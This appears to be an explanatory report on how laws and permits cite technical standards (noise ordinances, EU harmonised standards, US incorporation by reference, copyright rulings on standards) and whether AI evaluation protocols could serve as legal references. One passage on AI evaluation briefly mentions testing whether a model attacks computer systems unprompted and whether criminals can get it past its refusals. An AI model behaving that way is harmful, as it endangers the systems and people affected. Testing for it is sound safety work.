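# How laws, permits and contracts refer to technical standards, and whether AI evaluation protocols can serve the same way

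## What standards, calculation guidelines and AI evaluation protocols are

A technical standard is a published document, usually written by a committee, that sets requirements for a product or process, or a method of measuring something. A calculation guideline sets out how to compute a quantity, such as the noise at a house beside a planned road. Lawmakers, permitting authorities and the parties to contracts use both by writing down a duty and naming the document that gives the technical detail. The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) involves newer quantities, such as the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's test results, and the documents on how to obtain these numbers are still at an early stage.

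### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

Under the formal definition in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standard must rest on consensus and have the approval of a recognised body. Its rules or guidance must also be meant for many users to apply again and again (*Standard*, 2013). A company's in-house test procedure therefore falls outside the definition, however good it is, until a recognised body approves it by consensus.

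The main international standards bodies are the IEC, which covers electrical technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most other fields. Their members are national standards bodies. Professional organisations also write standards, among them the engineers' association IEEE, the National Fire Protection Association in the United States, and ASTM International, whose early work was on testing materials. *Documentary Standards*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists standards on the measurement of a cancer patient's radiation dose, food safety management and the hardness of composite materials in sports equipment. It also lists IEEE's 802.11 family for wireless internet, which specifies the frequency ranges that networks should use.

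NIST writes few standards itself, though the Federal Information Processing Standards for government computer systems are an exception. More often it publishes voluntary guidance, and nearly 570 of its technical staff take part in the work of more than 300 standards organisations. In building safety, for example, NIST investigated the collapses of the World Trade Center and of the Champlain Towers South building in Florida to recommend safer practice, but it leaves it to groups such as the International Code Council to turn recommendations into building codes.

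Europe has a more centralised system. The European committees CEN and CENELEC, the latter for electrical technology, bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, national members stop their own work on a topic once a European project on it begins. After publication, every member must adopt the European text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Most proposals come from industry and other interested parties, but CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* reports that around 30% of European Standards respond to a mandate from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association in the framework of EU legislation. In those cases, the legislator plans from the start for the law and the standard to work together.

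### How a committee reaches consensus

The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must seek to take all views into account, but unanimity is not necessary. The committee's leadership judges whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. Those who maintain an objection have a right to be heard and to appeal, but no veto.

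A project begins with a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work. These experts form a working group and act in a personal capacity, although national bodies appoint them. When they agree on a working draft, the committee circulates a version for eight to sixteen weeks and must respond to every comment. The committee can repeat this step until its chair finds consensus.

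All national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, they normally have another six weeks to vote on a final draft. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if 20 participating members vote 14 to 6 in favour and 20 other national bodies vote 15 to 5 in favour, the draft passes the first test with 70% but fails the second, because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

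ISO and IEC cancel a standards project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, does not count towards the limit. A committee can instead publish a Technical Specification if the subject is still under development, or a Publicly Available Specification if the need is urgent. A Publicly Available Specification requires only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. According to *Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, standards bodies generally review a standard at least every five years, and AI standards will probably need updating more often.

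Consensus on a method shows that manufacturers, authorities and other interested parties find it acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the method gives accurate results, which interlaboratory tests check more directly.

### Calculation guidelines

Some quantities have to be calculated because nobody can measure them in time. A planner, for example, may have to show that a new road will not be too loud before it is built. Germany's traffic noise ordinance, the *Verkehrslärmschutzverordnung* (Bundesregierung, 1990), requires whoever builds or substantially alters a public road to keep the noise at neighbouring properties within fixed limits. In residential areas these are 59 decibels by day and 49 by night, on the "A" scale that approximates human hearing. At hospitals and schools the limits are 57 and 47.

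An annex to the ordinance contains the calculation. For a long, straight lane with constant traffic conditions, the rating level L<sub>r</sub> is a sum:

L<sub>r</sub> = L<sub>m</sub> + D<sub>V</sub> + D<sub>StrO</sub> + D<sub>Stg</sub> + D<sub>S⊥</sub> + D<sub>BM</sub> + D<sub>B</sub> + K

L<sub>m</sub> is an average noise level that the planner reads from a diagram, given the forecast hourly traffic and the share of lorries. The D terms correct this level for, in order, the speed limit, the road surface, the gradient, the distance to the house, the damping effect of ground and weather, and obstacles such as noise barriers. K is a surcharge for junctions with traffic lights. For obstacles, and for roads that are not long and straight, the annex used to refer to the 1990 edition of the guidelines for noise protection on roads (RLS-90), which the transport ministry had announced in its official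 gazette. A newer edition, RLS-19, replaced it in March 2021.

Small details in such a method can have legal consequences. The annex requires planners to round the total up to a whole decibel, so a computed level of 59.1 becomes 60 and the road breaches a limit of 59.

Austria divides the same task between two guidelines. According to JUSLINE's *§ 7 BStLärmIV Ermittlung und Beurteilung*, a page in an Austrian legal database, planners use one to calculate the noise that traffic emits and the other to calculate how it spreads, and the ordinance identifies the edition of each by date.

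AI regulation already has a calculation guideline. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, covers what providers should estimate and how. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a provider can either track its use of graphics processors or work out the number of operations from the model's architecture.

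Here too the result depends on the inputs. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the total is about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold. If the provider assumes 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, the total is about 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the extra duties do not apply. Both speeds could be plausible estimates for the same hardware, so a common estimation method matters.

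### From legal duty to consequence

Both examples follow the same sequence, starting with a legal duty. A reference, meaning the words in a law, permit or contract that give an outside document legal effect, connects the duty to a named method. The method produces a number by measurement or calculation, and that number is compared with a threshold, the value at which a result has a legal or contractual consequence.

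| Link | Road noise in Germany (until 2021) | Training compute in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Keep noise at neighbouring properties within limits | Notify the Commission of very large models and meet extra obligations |
| Reference | The ordinance's annex names RLS-90 | The Act names no document; the Commission's guidelines came later |
| Method | The annex's equation, with RLS-90 for obstacles and complex roads | Tracking processor use, or counting operations from the architecture |
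| Number | Rating level in whole decibels | Floating-point operations |
| Threshold | 59 by day and 49 by night in residential areas | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Consequence | The plan needs more noise protection | Notification within two weeks, and further obligations |

A text can specify a method, a threshold, or both. The German ordinance specifies both. A standard hardness test for a composite material specifies only a method and leaves the buyer to decide how hard a tennis racket must be. The AI Act's computation rule initially set a threshold without naming a method. Providers therefore have to submit the methodology along with the estimate, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

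People also revise limits and calculation methods for different reasons. Deciding how much noise a resident should have to tolerate is partly a political judgement, while working out how sound travels around a barrier is a question for acoustics. The German ordinance obliges the government to report to parliament every ten years on whether the limits still match research into the effects of noise. A new calculation method can move a house from one side of an unchanged limit to the other, so someone who agrees to a limit without knowing the method can't tell what it will require in practice.

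### What an AI model evaluation measures

An AI model evaluation uses organised testing to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Some specialists, however, call a single benchmark an "evaluation".

In July 2026 a group of government bodies published advice on such testing. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and the group began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* distinguishes several kinds of test, four of which matter most for regulation:

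- **Capability tests** measure how well a model performs certain tasks. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, or open-ended ones that a person or another model grades against a written scoring guide. In agentic tests the model uses tools and works through a long series of steps.
- **Propensity tests** measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- **Safeguard tests**, or red-teaming, look for ways around the technical measures that developers add to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions.
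- **Human uplift studies** measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, compared with what they could do otherwise, for example with an internet search.

Testing a model for the risk of computer attacks takes several kinds of test, because each measures something different. A capability test measures whether the model can write working attack code. A propensity test measures whether it tends to attack systems when nobody has asked it to, and a safeguard test measures whether a criminal can get it to help despite its refusals. An uplift study would give the same hacking task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with a search engine. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is ten percentage points. Uplift may be small even for a model with an excellent capability score.

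None of these tests contains a threshold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly distinguishes risk assessment, in which an organisation decides which harms are acceptable, from evaluation, which shows whether and how often failures occur. In the sequence above, evaluation supplies the number.

### The evaluation protocol

Naming a benchmark is not enough to fix that number. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, can be run in more than one way. El Filali and Bedar explain that one method looks at the probability the model assigns to each answer letter, without having it write an answer. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can overstate the ability of models that suit the exam's format. Letting the model write its answers in full is closer to ordinary use but harder to score. Even the spacing in the prompt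 can shift results considerably. A contract that asked for "80% on MMLU" would not specify any of these details.

An evaluation protocol closes the gap. The Network defines it as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". This covers how testers choose test items, format prompts, query the model and score its outputs. A protocol sets out how to apply a benchmark, roughly as the German annex, with its diagrams and rounding rule, sets out how to calculate road noise.

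The Network's document is best-practice advice for outside testers and, unlike an ISO standard, did not go through committee drafts and national votes. It deals mainly with automatically graded capability tests and leaves agentic, propensity and safeguard tests and uplift studies to other guidance. For much of what a regulator might want to know about a model, it therefore defines what a protocol is and gives some general principles, but no procedure to follow.

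European law already assumes that such procedures exist. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the class that the computation threshold is meant to identify, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance beyond this phrase and names no method, so providers must decide for themselves what it means. Could a shared evaluation protocol supply the method, as RLS-90 did for German road builders? And who would bear the risk if the protocol were wrong or out of date?

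## How a law refers to a technical standard

Drafters who refer to a technical standard in a law have to decide which edition applies and what happens to someone who uses another method. Those choices determine who has to prove what in a dispute and who bears the risk if the standard is wrong or outdated.

### Edition and strength

*References to standards in regulations*, a short glossary from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), describes three kinds of reference. A dated reference identifies one edition, usually by number and year, and later revisions do not apply until the regulator amends the regulation. An undated reference usually gives only the number, and revisions apply automatically. A general reference covers all the standards of a certain body or field without listing them.

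A reference can also be exclusive, which makes the standard compulsory because following it is the only way to meet the legal requirement, or indicative, which makes following it one accepted way among others. EU law's reference to the European toy standards is indicative, so a toy maker may follow them or prove in some other way that a toy is safe. For nickel in jewellery and other objects that touch the skin, EU chemicals law makes an exclusive reference to CEN test methods, so a manufacturer cannot substitute its own.

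Some documents have influence even though no law refers to them. For example, the European Commission's guidelines on estimating training compute are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider may count operations differently if it can persuade the Commission that its count is sound.

The loosest technique is a general clause such as "state of the art" or "best available techniques". A legislator can link the clause to a standard or leave authorities and courts to determine what it requires, usually with the help of experts. The wording affects how hard that is. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained that for "generally recognised rules of technology" a court need only establish what most practitioners accept. For "state of the art", it must examine the forefront of technical development and consider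 disagreements among engineers. "State of science and technology", the strictest formula, requires the precautions considered necessary according to the latest research, even if they are not yet technically feasible.

| Form | Who has to prove what | Who carries the risk of a poor standard |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive reference | The authority shows a departure from the standard. A better method is no defence. | The public if the standard is too weak, the regulated firm if it is out of date |
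| Indicative reference | A firm that followed the standard shows only that. A firm that did not has to justify its whole method. | Mainly the public, until an authority shows that the standard falls short |
| Guideline followed in practice | A firm that departs from it has to persuade the authority. The authority has to defend its decision under the law itself. | Both sides, because a court may reject the guideline |
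| General clause | Each side argues from expert evidence, and a standard is one piece of it. | The firm, which may learn only afterwards that its method was not good enough |

Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to a general clause, because it refers to the state of the art without naming a protocol. The bottom row therefore applies to developers of the largest models, unless they rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice.

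### Incorporation by reference in the United States

US federal agencies have to publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and then in the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. The law professor Bremer explains in *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* that a 1966 provision of the Freedom of Information Act allows incorporation by reference, in which outside material counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, a rule refers to it, and the Director of the Federal Register approves.

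Federal policy encourages the practice. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, where that is practical and lawful. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, gives guidance on doing so. By January 2018, federal regulations contained more than 17,000 references to private standards. Officials at the Federal Register have roughly estimated that the Code of Federal Regulations would be six or seven times as long if it reproduced everything it incorporates by reference.

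Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code sets out the procedure, and the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) explains it to agencies:

1. The agency chooses a standard and an edition. The Office gives no advice on either, but recommends that the agency explain its choice of edition.
2. The agency discusses the standard in the proposed rule, and the public comments. The Office reviews the proposal informally at this stage.
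3. Before it publishes the final rule, the agency sends the Director a formal request for approval.
4. The Director checks that the material is a published standard, specification or something similar, and that the people affected can obtain and use it. The agency also has to show that the reference benefits the government and those people, or that it saves a substantial amount of printing.
5. The final rule gives the title, date, edition and publisher. From then on the standard has the force of law.

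If the Director refuses, the agency has to print the text in full or drop the requirement.

Only a dated reference fits this procedure. Part 51 limits each approval to a specific edition, because that is the text the Director checked and the public could comment on. An undated reference would allow a private committee to change a federal rule without either step. Courts and agencies also need to know exactly what the law required on a given day before they can enforce it.

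A drawback is that rules go out of date. To adopt a newer edition, an agency typically has to run another round of notice and comment, and it may have more urgent things to do. Bremer, in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, pointed out that the workplace safety agency OSHA was still citing crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers build to current standards, so a construction company may be unable to buy a crane that complies, even though the newer cranes are probably safer. Agencies can reduce the problem by accepting newer equipment as equivalent or by not enforcing the old standard.

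The procedure would also cause difficulties for an AI evaluation protocol. The Office presumes that documents written by federal agencies are ineligible, with exceptions for unusual material and for texts that are impractical to print. A regulator that wanted to make a NIST protocol compulsory would normally have to reproduce it in the rule. Incorporated material must also be reasonably available, which is hard to reconcile with keeping test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. An agency might incorporate the test procedure without the questions, but then the incorporated text would not fully determine the result.

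### The European route to a presumption of conformity

The EU relies mainly on indicative references. Its product laws state the results manufacturers must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the detail. European committees write these standards at the Commission's request. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process, using AI as its example.

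The Commission first issues a request that identifies the legal provisions that need standards, sets target dates and indicates what kind of document it expects. If the standards bodies accept, a technical committee starts drafting. For AI, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC. The drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. They also write Annex Z, which maps the requirements in the standard to particular provisions of the law.

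Independent consultants appointed by the Commission then check whether this mapping is sound, and the national standards bodies then comment and vote. Once CEN or CENELEC has adopted the standard, it has effect under the law in question only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

A manufacturer that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its product meets the matching legal requirements unless shown otherwise. Suppose an inspector doubts that a toy is safe. If the toy passed the tests in the cited standard, the maker can produce the test report, and the inspector has to show that the toy is still dangerous. If the maker designed its own tests, it has to defend them first. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the presumption shifts the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply. Its reach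 depends on Annex Z, the part of the standard that maps its clauses to legal requirements. A vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

This matters a great deal to a small company, which may not have the means to develop and defend its own test method. But the presumption helps only once a standard exists. According to the Romanian news site Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, the Commission puts the average time to produce a European standard at six years, and legal duties often take effect before the technical detail is ready, as has happened with the delayed standards for the AI Act.

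### Undated references in Canada

Canadian federal regulators, unlike US federal agencies, can choose between incorporating a fixed edition of a standard and incorporating the standard "as amended from time to time", which Canadians call an ambulatory reference. A 2015 amendment to the Statutory Instruments Act gave them express authority to incorporate documents by reference. The Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018) counts more than 5,000 references to standards in federal, provincial and territorial regulations and advises on when to use each form.

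The Council recommends a dated reference if the regulator needs one exact technical solution or is unsure how later editions will change. It also recommends one if the regulation cites a particular clause or table, because a revision can change the numbering. In one example, underground steel tanks must meet CAN/ULC-S603-14, where the last two digits stand for 2014. For sectors in which technology changes quickly, the Council recommends an undated reference because a dated one would soon be obsolete.

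Regulators still need to monitor an undated reference, because the standards body can withdraw the standard or replace it with another, leaving the regulation citing a standard that is no longer in effect. The Council therefore urges regulators to take part in the committees whose standards they cite.

Both pieces of advice would apply to AI evaluation. The technology changes quickly, which favours an undated reference. But a regulator would find it hard to predict what the next edition of a testing protocol will measure, or how strictly, which favours a dated one.

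### Whether private committees make law

References of this kind give privately written text the force of law, and critics object that nobody elected the people who wrote it. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the 2018 International Building Code in a single sentence. A private body, the International Code Council, wrote that code, which includes standards from ASTM International in its requirements. A builder in Philadelphia can therefore break the law by using steel piles that don't meet an ASTM standard the city's own code never mentions.

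A dated reference answers part of the objection. Philadelphia adopted a fixed text, so later decisions by ASTM's committees don't change the city's law. Federal policy adds another limit. In Bremer's account, Circular A-119 distinguishes technical standards, which deal with matters such as the size or strength of a product, from regulatory standards, which set overall goals and which agencies should write themselves.

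In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, October 2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered whether it could interpret a privately written standard. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, the building cracked, and the repairs cost about €1.55 million. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

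The EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It acknowledged that a private body had written the standard and that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means. But the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, the directive's essential requirements strictly governed the content, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference.

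The Court also limited those effects, holding that an Irish court deciding a dispute between buyer and seller did not have to use the standard's test methods or presume that stone made to the standard was fit for use. A supplier can therefore benefit from the presumption when it places a product on the market and still lose a contract case over the same product.

The Court's reasoning depends on the Commission's supervision being real and on the committees hearing from more than the largest companies, and both are in dispute. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Small firms want a stronger voice in a planned new EU law on standardisation (Small Business Standards, *Joint position paper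 on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The Commission's proposal for that law would require standards bodies to ensure that small firms, academics, public authorities and civil society can take part.

The seriousness of the objection also depends on what the committee decides. If the committee sets only the method for measuring nickel release, the legislator still decides how much nickel is too much. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI. General standards would define families of tests, and separate documents for each sector would set the thresholds, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The separation is never complete, as the road noise rules showed. The objection is therefore strongest where an undated, exclusive reference lets a committee set both the method and the limit, and much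 weaker where a dated, indicative reference covers only the method.

### Whether the public must pay to read the law

Most standards bodies sell their standards, including those that laws refer to. For the US pipeline safety rules, Bremer found that about two-thirds of the incorporated standards were available online for free, usually in a read-only format. Buying a standard cost $150 on average and $630 at most, and a complete set cost $9,477.85. Inspecting the standards in person for free usually meant a trip to Washington. Even before a rule is adopted, someone who wants to comment on it may have to buy the standard to understand the proposal.

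*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel release. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests and copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both the refusal and the General Court's judgment.

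The Court built on *James Elliott*, reasoning that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the rule of law requires free access to them, so that people can learn their rights and obligations and check whether a product meets the requirements. Compliance with the toy standards was voluntary, but the Court observed that manufacturers who wanted to prove safety another way could face extra costs and administrative difficulties. The nickel test was compulsory. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, so it did not need to decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

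American courts have treated the issue as a question of copyright. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes an unresolved split among the federal appeals courts. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled that a guide to used car prices kept its copyright after a state referred to it, and warned that the opposite rule might amount to taking private property without compensation. In *Veeck* (2002) the Fifth Circuit held that a model building code enters the public domain once a town adopts it as law. In 2020 the Supreme Court decided that nobody can hold copyright in what judges and legislators write as part of their duties. Lower courts have since found that this rule does not cover standards written by private bodies.

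Recent cases therefore mostly depend on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, DC held that fair use allowed the non-profit Public.Resource.Org to post incorporated standards for free. The ruling left open whether a company could do the same.

UpCodes, a start-up with a searchable library of building codes, put ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium online in April 2024. Anyone with a free account can read them, and the company charges for extra tools. ASTM asked for an order to stop the publication while its lawsuit proceeded. In the Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), decided on 7 April, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states refused and found that UpCodes would probably win on fair use. It weighed four factors:

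- **Purpose.** ASTM publishes standards to spread current best practice. UpCodes publishes the law, including old editions that ASTM has replaced but that building codes still cite. The court gave little weight to the fact that UpCodes is a business.
- **Nature of the work.** Technical standards are mostly factual, and copyright protects such works less strongly than fiction.
- **Amount copied.** UpCodes copied the standards in full, which was reasonable because the building code gives legal effect to whole standards. Even the optional appendices matter. The standard for steel pipe piles sets a tolerance for wall thickness, and a table in its appendix gives the minimum thickness that results.
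- **Effect on the market.** The court considered this factor undecided. ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but there was no evidence of how much comes from those that laws incorporate.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* criticises the ruling on behalf of copyright owners, arguing that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with the actual purpose of the copying. The ruling concerns only a preliminary order, and ASTM can still present better evidence of lost sales. Not all courts have agreed with it. In 2024 a federal court in California declined to rule for UpCodes on fair use in a similar suit by the National Fire Protection Association, and the parties settled before trial.

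Standards bodies reply that sales of standards pay for bringing experts together and organising reviews and votes, work that saves governments the cost of writing technical rules themselves. They argue that free access would lead to fewer or worse standards. The Third Circuit took this risk seriously but lacked the evidence to assess it.

The limited evidence suggests that the sales a publisher loses to free copies depend on the type of reference. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and sales of the old editions had fallen significantly after the updates. When a law refers to an old edition, a free copy of that edition takes few customers from the current one. An undated reference would always make the newest edition binding, and professionals buy that edition, so free copies could reduce sales more. A legislature that wants its references to stay current and free to read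 may therefore have to find another way to pay the authors. If federal employees write the document, as they would for a NIST testing protocol, US law grants no copyright in it and taxpayers have already covered the cost.

Legislators in the United States and Europe are considering how copyright should apply to standards incorporated into law. The Pro Codes Act, pending in Congress, would let standards bodies keep their copyright in incorporated standards if they make them free to read online. They would not have to allow printing or downloading. Mondaq's *IBR And Fair Use*, a legal commentary that favours the bill, notes that it would leave the fair use defence unchanged, so UpCodes could concede that ASTM's copyright is valid and still win on fair use.

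In the EU, the proposal that the Commission presented on 6 October 2026 would write the 2024 judgment into legislation. Dedicated online repositories would offer harmonised standards for free, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. About 3,650 standards are concerned, according to Gândul. The Commission also wants to cut the average drafting time to four years and to clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback when no standard is ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree.

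## Prescribed methods in permits and product approvals

Authorities have to decide whether to approve a wind farm or a new car model before anyone can observe it in everyday use. They rely on a number from a prescribed method, so an error in the method affects every approval based on it. This happened with noise forecasts for German wind farms and emission tests for European cars.

### Wind-farm noise and ISO 9613-2

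In Germany, a wind turbine at least 50 metres tall needs a permit under the federal pollution control act, and the applicant has to forecast its noise. The noise limits are in the *TA Lärm*, a 1998 federal regulation on noise from industrial and commercial installations. *Immissionsrichtwerte nach TA Lärm* (Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt, 2019) lists night limits of 35 dB(A) in purely residential areas, 40 in general residential areas and 45 in mixed areas.

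Formally, the TA Lärm is an instruction to authorities, but it also binds the courts. According to the Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), this is because the TA Lärm's function is to give concrete content to the act's vague term "harmful environmental effects".

The TA Lärm refers to ISO 9613-2, an international standard on outdoor sound, for calculating how sound travels from the source to a house. The reference is to a specific version, a German draft of September 1997. The standard gives an estimated accuracy of plus or minus 3 decibels, but only for distances between 100 and 1,000 metres and an average height of source and listener of no more than 30 metres. According to LUBW's *Leitfaden Schallpegelmessungen WEA* (2021), a guide from Baden-Württemberg's environment agency, this means the source can be no higher than about 60 metres, whereas the hubs of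 modern wind turbines are usually well over 100 metres high.

Authorities used the standard for tall turbines anyway. It contains a general method, which treats low and high frequencies separately, and a simpler "alternative" method, which uses a single value. The LAI, a working group of federal and state authorities, recommended the alternative method in 2005 because it predicted higher levels for elevated sources and so seemed cautious. In April 2015 the planning office SOLvent (2015) still used it in a permit application for a turbine with a hub height of 138 metres.

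### What measurements at tall turbines found

North Rhine-Westphalia's environment agency commissioned tests of the method. *Schalltechnischer Bericht der erweiterten Hauptuntersuchung* (Engelen and Wenzel, 2014) reports measurements from ten nights in 2012 and 2013 at two turbines with hubs 98 metres high, surrounded mostly by fields and meadows.

Turbine noise is hard to measure from far away, because turbines are loudest in strong wind, which makes noise itself. The manufacturer therefore programmed a mode that turned the rotors faster in light wind, and other turbines in the area stood still. The engineers recorded the sound close to the turbines and, at the same time, at points roughly 500, 750 and 1,000 metres away. They then calculated the noise that each version of ISO 9613-2 predicted at those points.

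| Distance downwind | Measured level minus alternative method | Measured level minus general method without ground absorption |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 m | +1.0 dB | +0.3 dB |
| About 750 m | +3.2 dB | +0.9 dB |
| About 1,000 m | +4.1 dB | +1.1 dB |

The alternative method underestimated the noise, and the error grew with distance, because its formula overstated how much sound the ground absorbs. Soft soil absorbs much of the sound that travels close to it, but sound from a high hub reaches a house from above, so the ground absorbs little of it. The measured level fell by about 6 decibels with each doubling of the distance, which is what spreading alone would produce. The general method did even worse when the engineers entered soft, absorbent ground.

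The evidence came from one site and one type of turbine, with only eight comparisons at 1,000 metres. When Engelen and Wenzel removed the largest deviations, the gap at that distance shrank only from 4.1 to 3.6 decibels. Later measurements for the state of Schleswig-Holstein and for a renewable energy association agreed with theirs, according to LANUV NRW's *Schallprognosen für Windenergieanlagen nach dem „Interimsverfahren“* (2018).

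The German Wind Energy Association (BWE) objects that forecasts without ground absorption are now regularly too high. Its *Positionspapier zu Langzeitmessungen von Schallimmissionen* argues that they ignore the direction in which turbines radiate sound. Engelen and Wenzel's data give this some support. The calculation without ground absorption was 2.2 decibels too high at points about 45 degrees from the downwind direction. But a forecast is supposed to cover the unfavourable case in which the wind blows from the turbine to the house, so some overestimate in other conditions is intended.

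### One wind farm, two results

In 2015 the acoustics committee of DIN, the German standards body, published an "interim procedure" for wind turbine noise. It leaves out ground absorption and calculates the sound lost in the air separately for each frequency band. In the talk *Das Interimsverfahren in der Praxis*, the permit official Agatz (2019) pointed out that the document is a record of a committee discussion and never went through the process for adopting a standard.

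Suppose a developer plans ten turbines, each 1,500 metres from the same house and each with a sound power of 105 dB(A) and a hub 100 metres high. Under the alternative method, the level at the house is

L = L<sub>W</sub> − A<sub>div</sub> − A<sub>atm</sub> − A<sub>gr</sub> + 3 + 10 log<sub>10</sub>(n)

L<sub>W</sub> is the sound power of one turbine, and n is the number of turbines. A<sub>div</sub> is the loss from spreading, 20 log<sub>10</sub>(d) + 11, which is 74.5 decibels at a distance d of 1,500 metres. A<sub>atm</sub> is the loss in the air, which the method sets at a flat 1.9 decibels per kilometre. The 3 decibels account for sound that the ground reflects towards the house. A<sub>gr</sub> is the disputed ground absorption:

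A<sub>gr</sub> = 4.8 − (2h<sub>m</sub>/d) × (17 + 300/d)

Here h<sub>m</sub> is the average height of the sound path, about 52 metres in this case, so A<sub>gr</sub> is 3.6 decibels.

The interim procedure sets A<sub>gr</sub> to zero. It also accounts for air absorbing high-pitched sound faster than low-pitched sound, at about 1.9 decibels per kilometre in the 500-hertz band and 9.7 in the 2,000-hertz band. For the typical turbine spectrum in the LAI's later guidance, air absorbs a total of 3.9 decibels over 1,500 metres.

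| Step | Alternative method | Interim procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound power of one turbine | 105.0 | 105.0 |
| Spreading | −74.5 | −74.5 |
| Loss in the air | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Reflection from the ground | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Ground absorption | −3.6 | 0 |
| Ten turbines instead of one | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| **Forecast level, dB(A)** | **37.0** | **39.6** |
| Margin for uncertainty | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| **Level to compare with the limit of 40** | **39.5** | **41.7** |

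The same wind farm passes under one method and fails under the other. A developer who removed the ground term but kept the flat rate for air would get 40.6 decibels, over the limit even without a margin. Turbines with a lower-pitched sound come closer to 40.6. The operator could comply under the interim procedure by switching off four of the ten turbines at night, which lowers the level by 2.2 decibels.

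The difference can be smaller. At a real wind farm with 35 turbines, LANUV NRW found that the interim procedure gave higher levels, by at most 2.5 decibels, at 65 of 77 locations and equal or lower levels at the other 12. The air and ground corrections partly cancel each other out, so adding a fixed amount to an old forecast does not produce the new one.

### How authorities changed the method without changing the law

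The change came through guidance, although the federal government could have amended the TA Lärm. LAI's *Hinweise zum Schallimmissionsschutz bei Windkraftanlagen (WKA)*, adopted in September 2017, called for the interim procedure for turbines above 30 metres. The guidance makes a dated reference to the 2015 version of that procedure. For measuring a turbine's own sound, it makes an undated reference to an industry guideline, so whichever revision is current applies.

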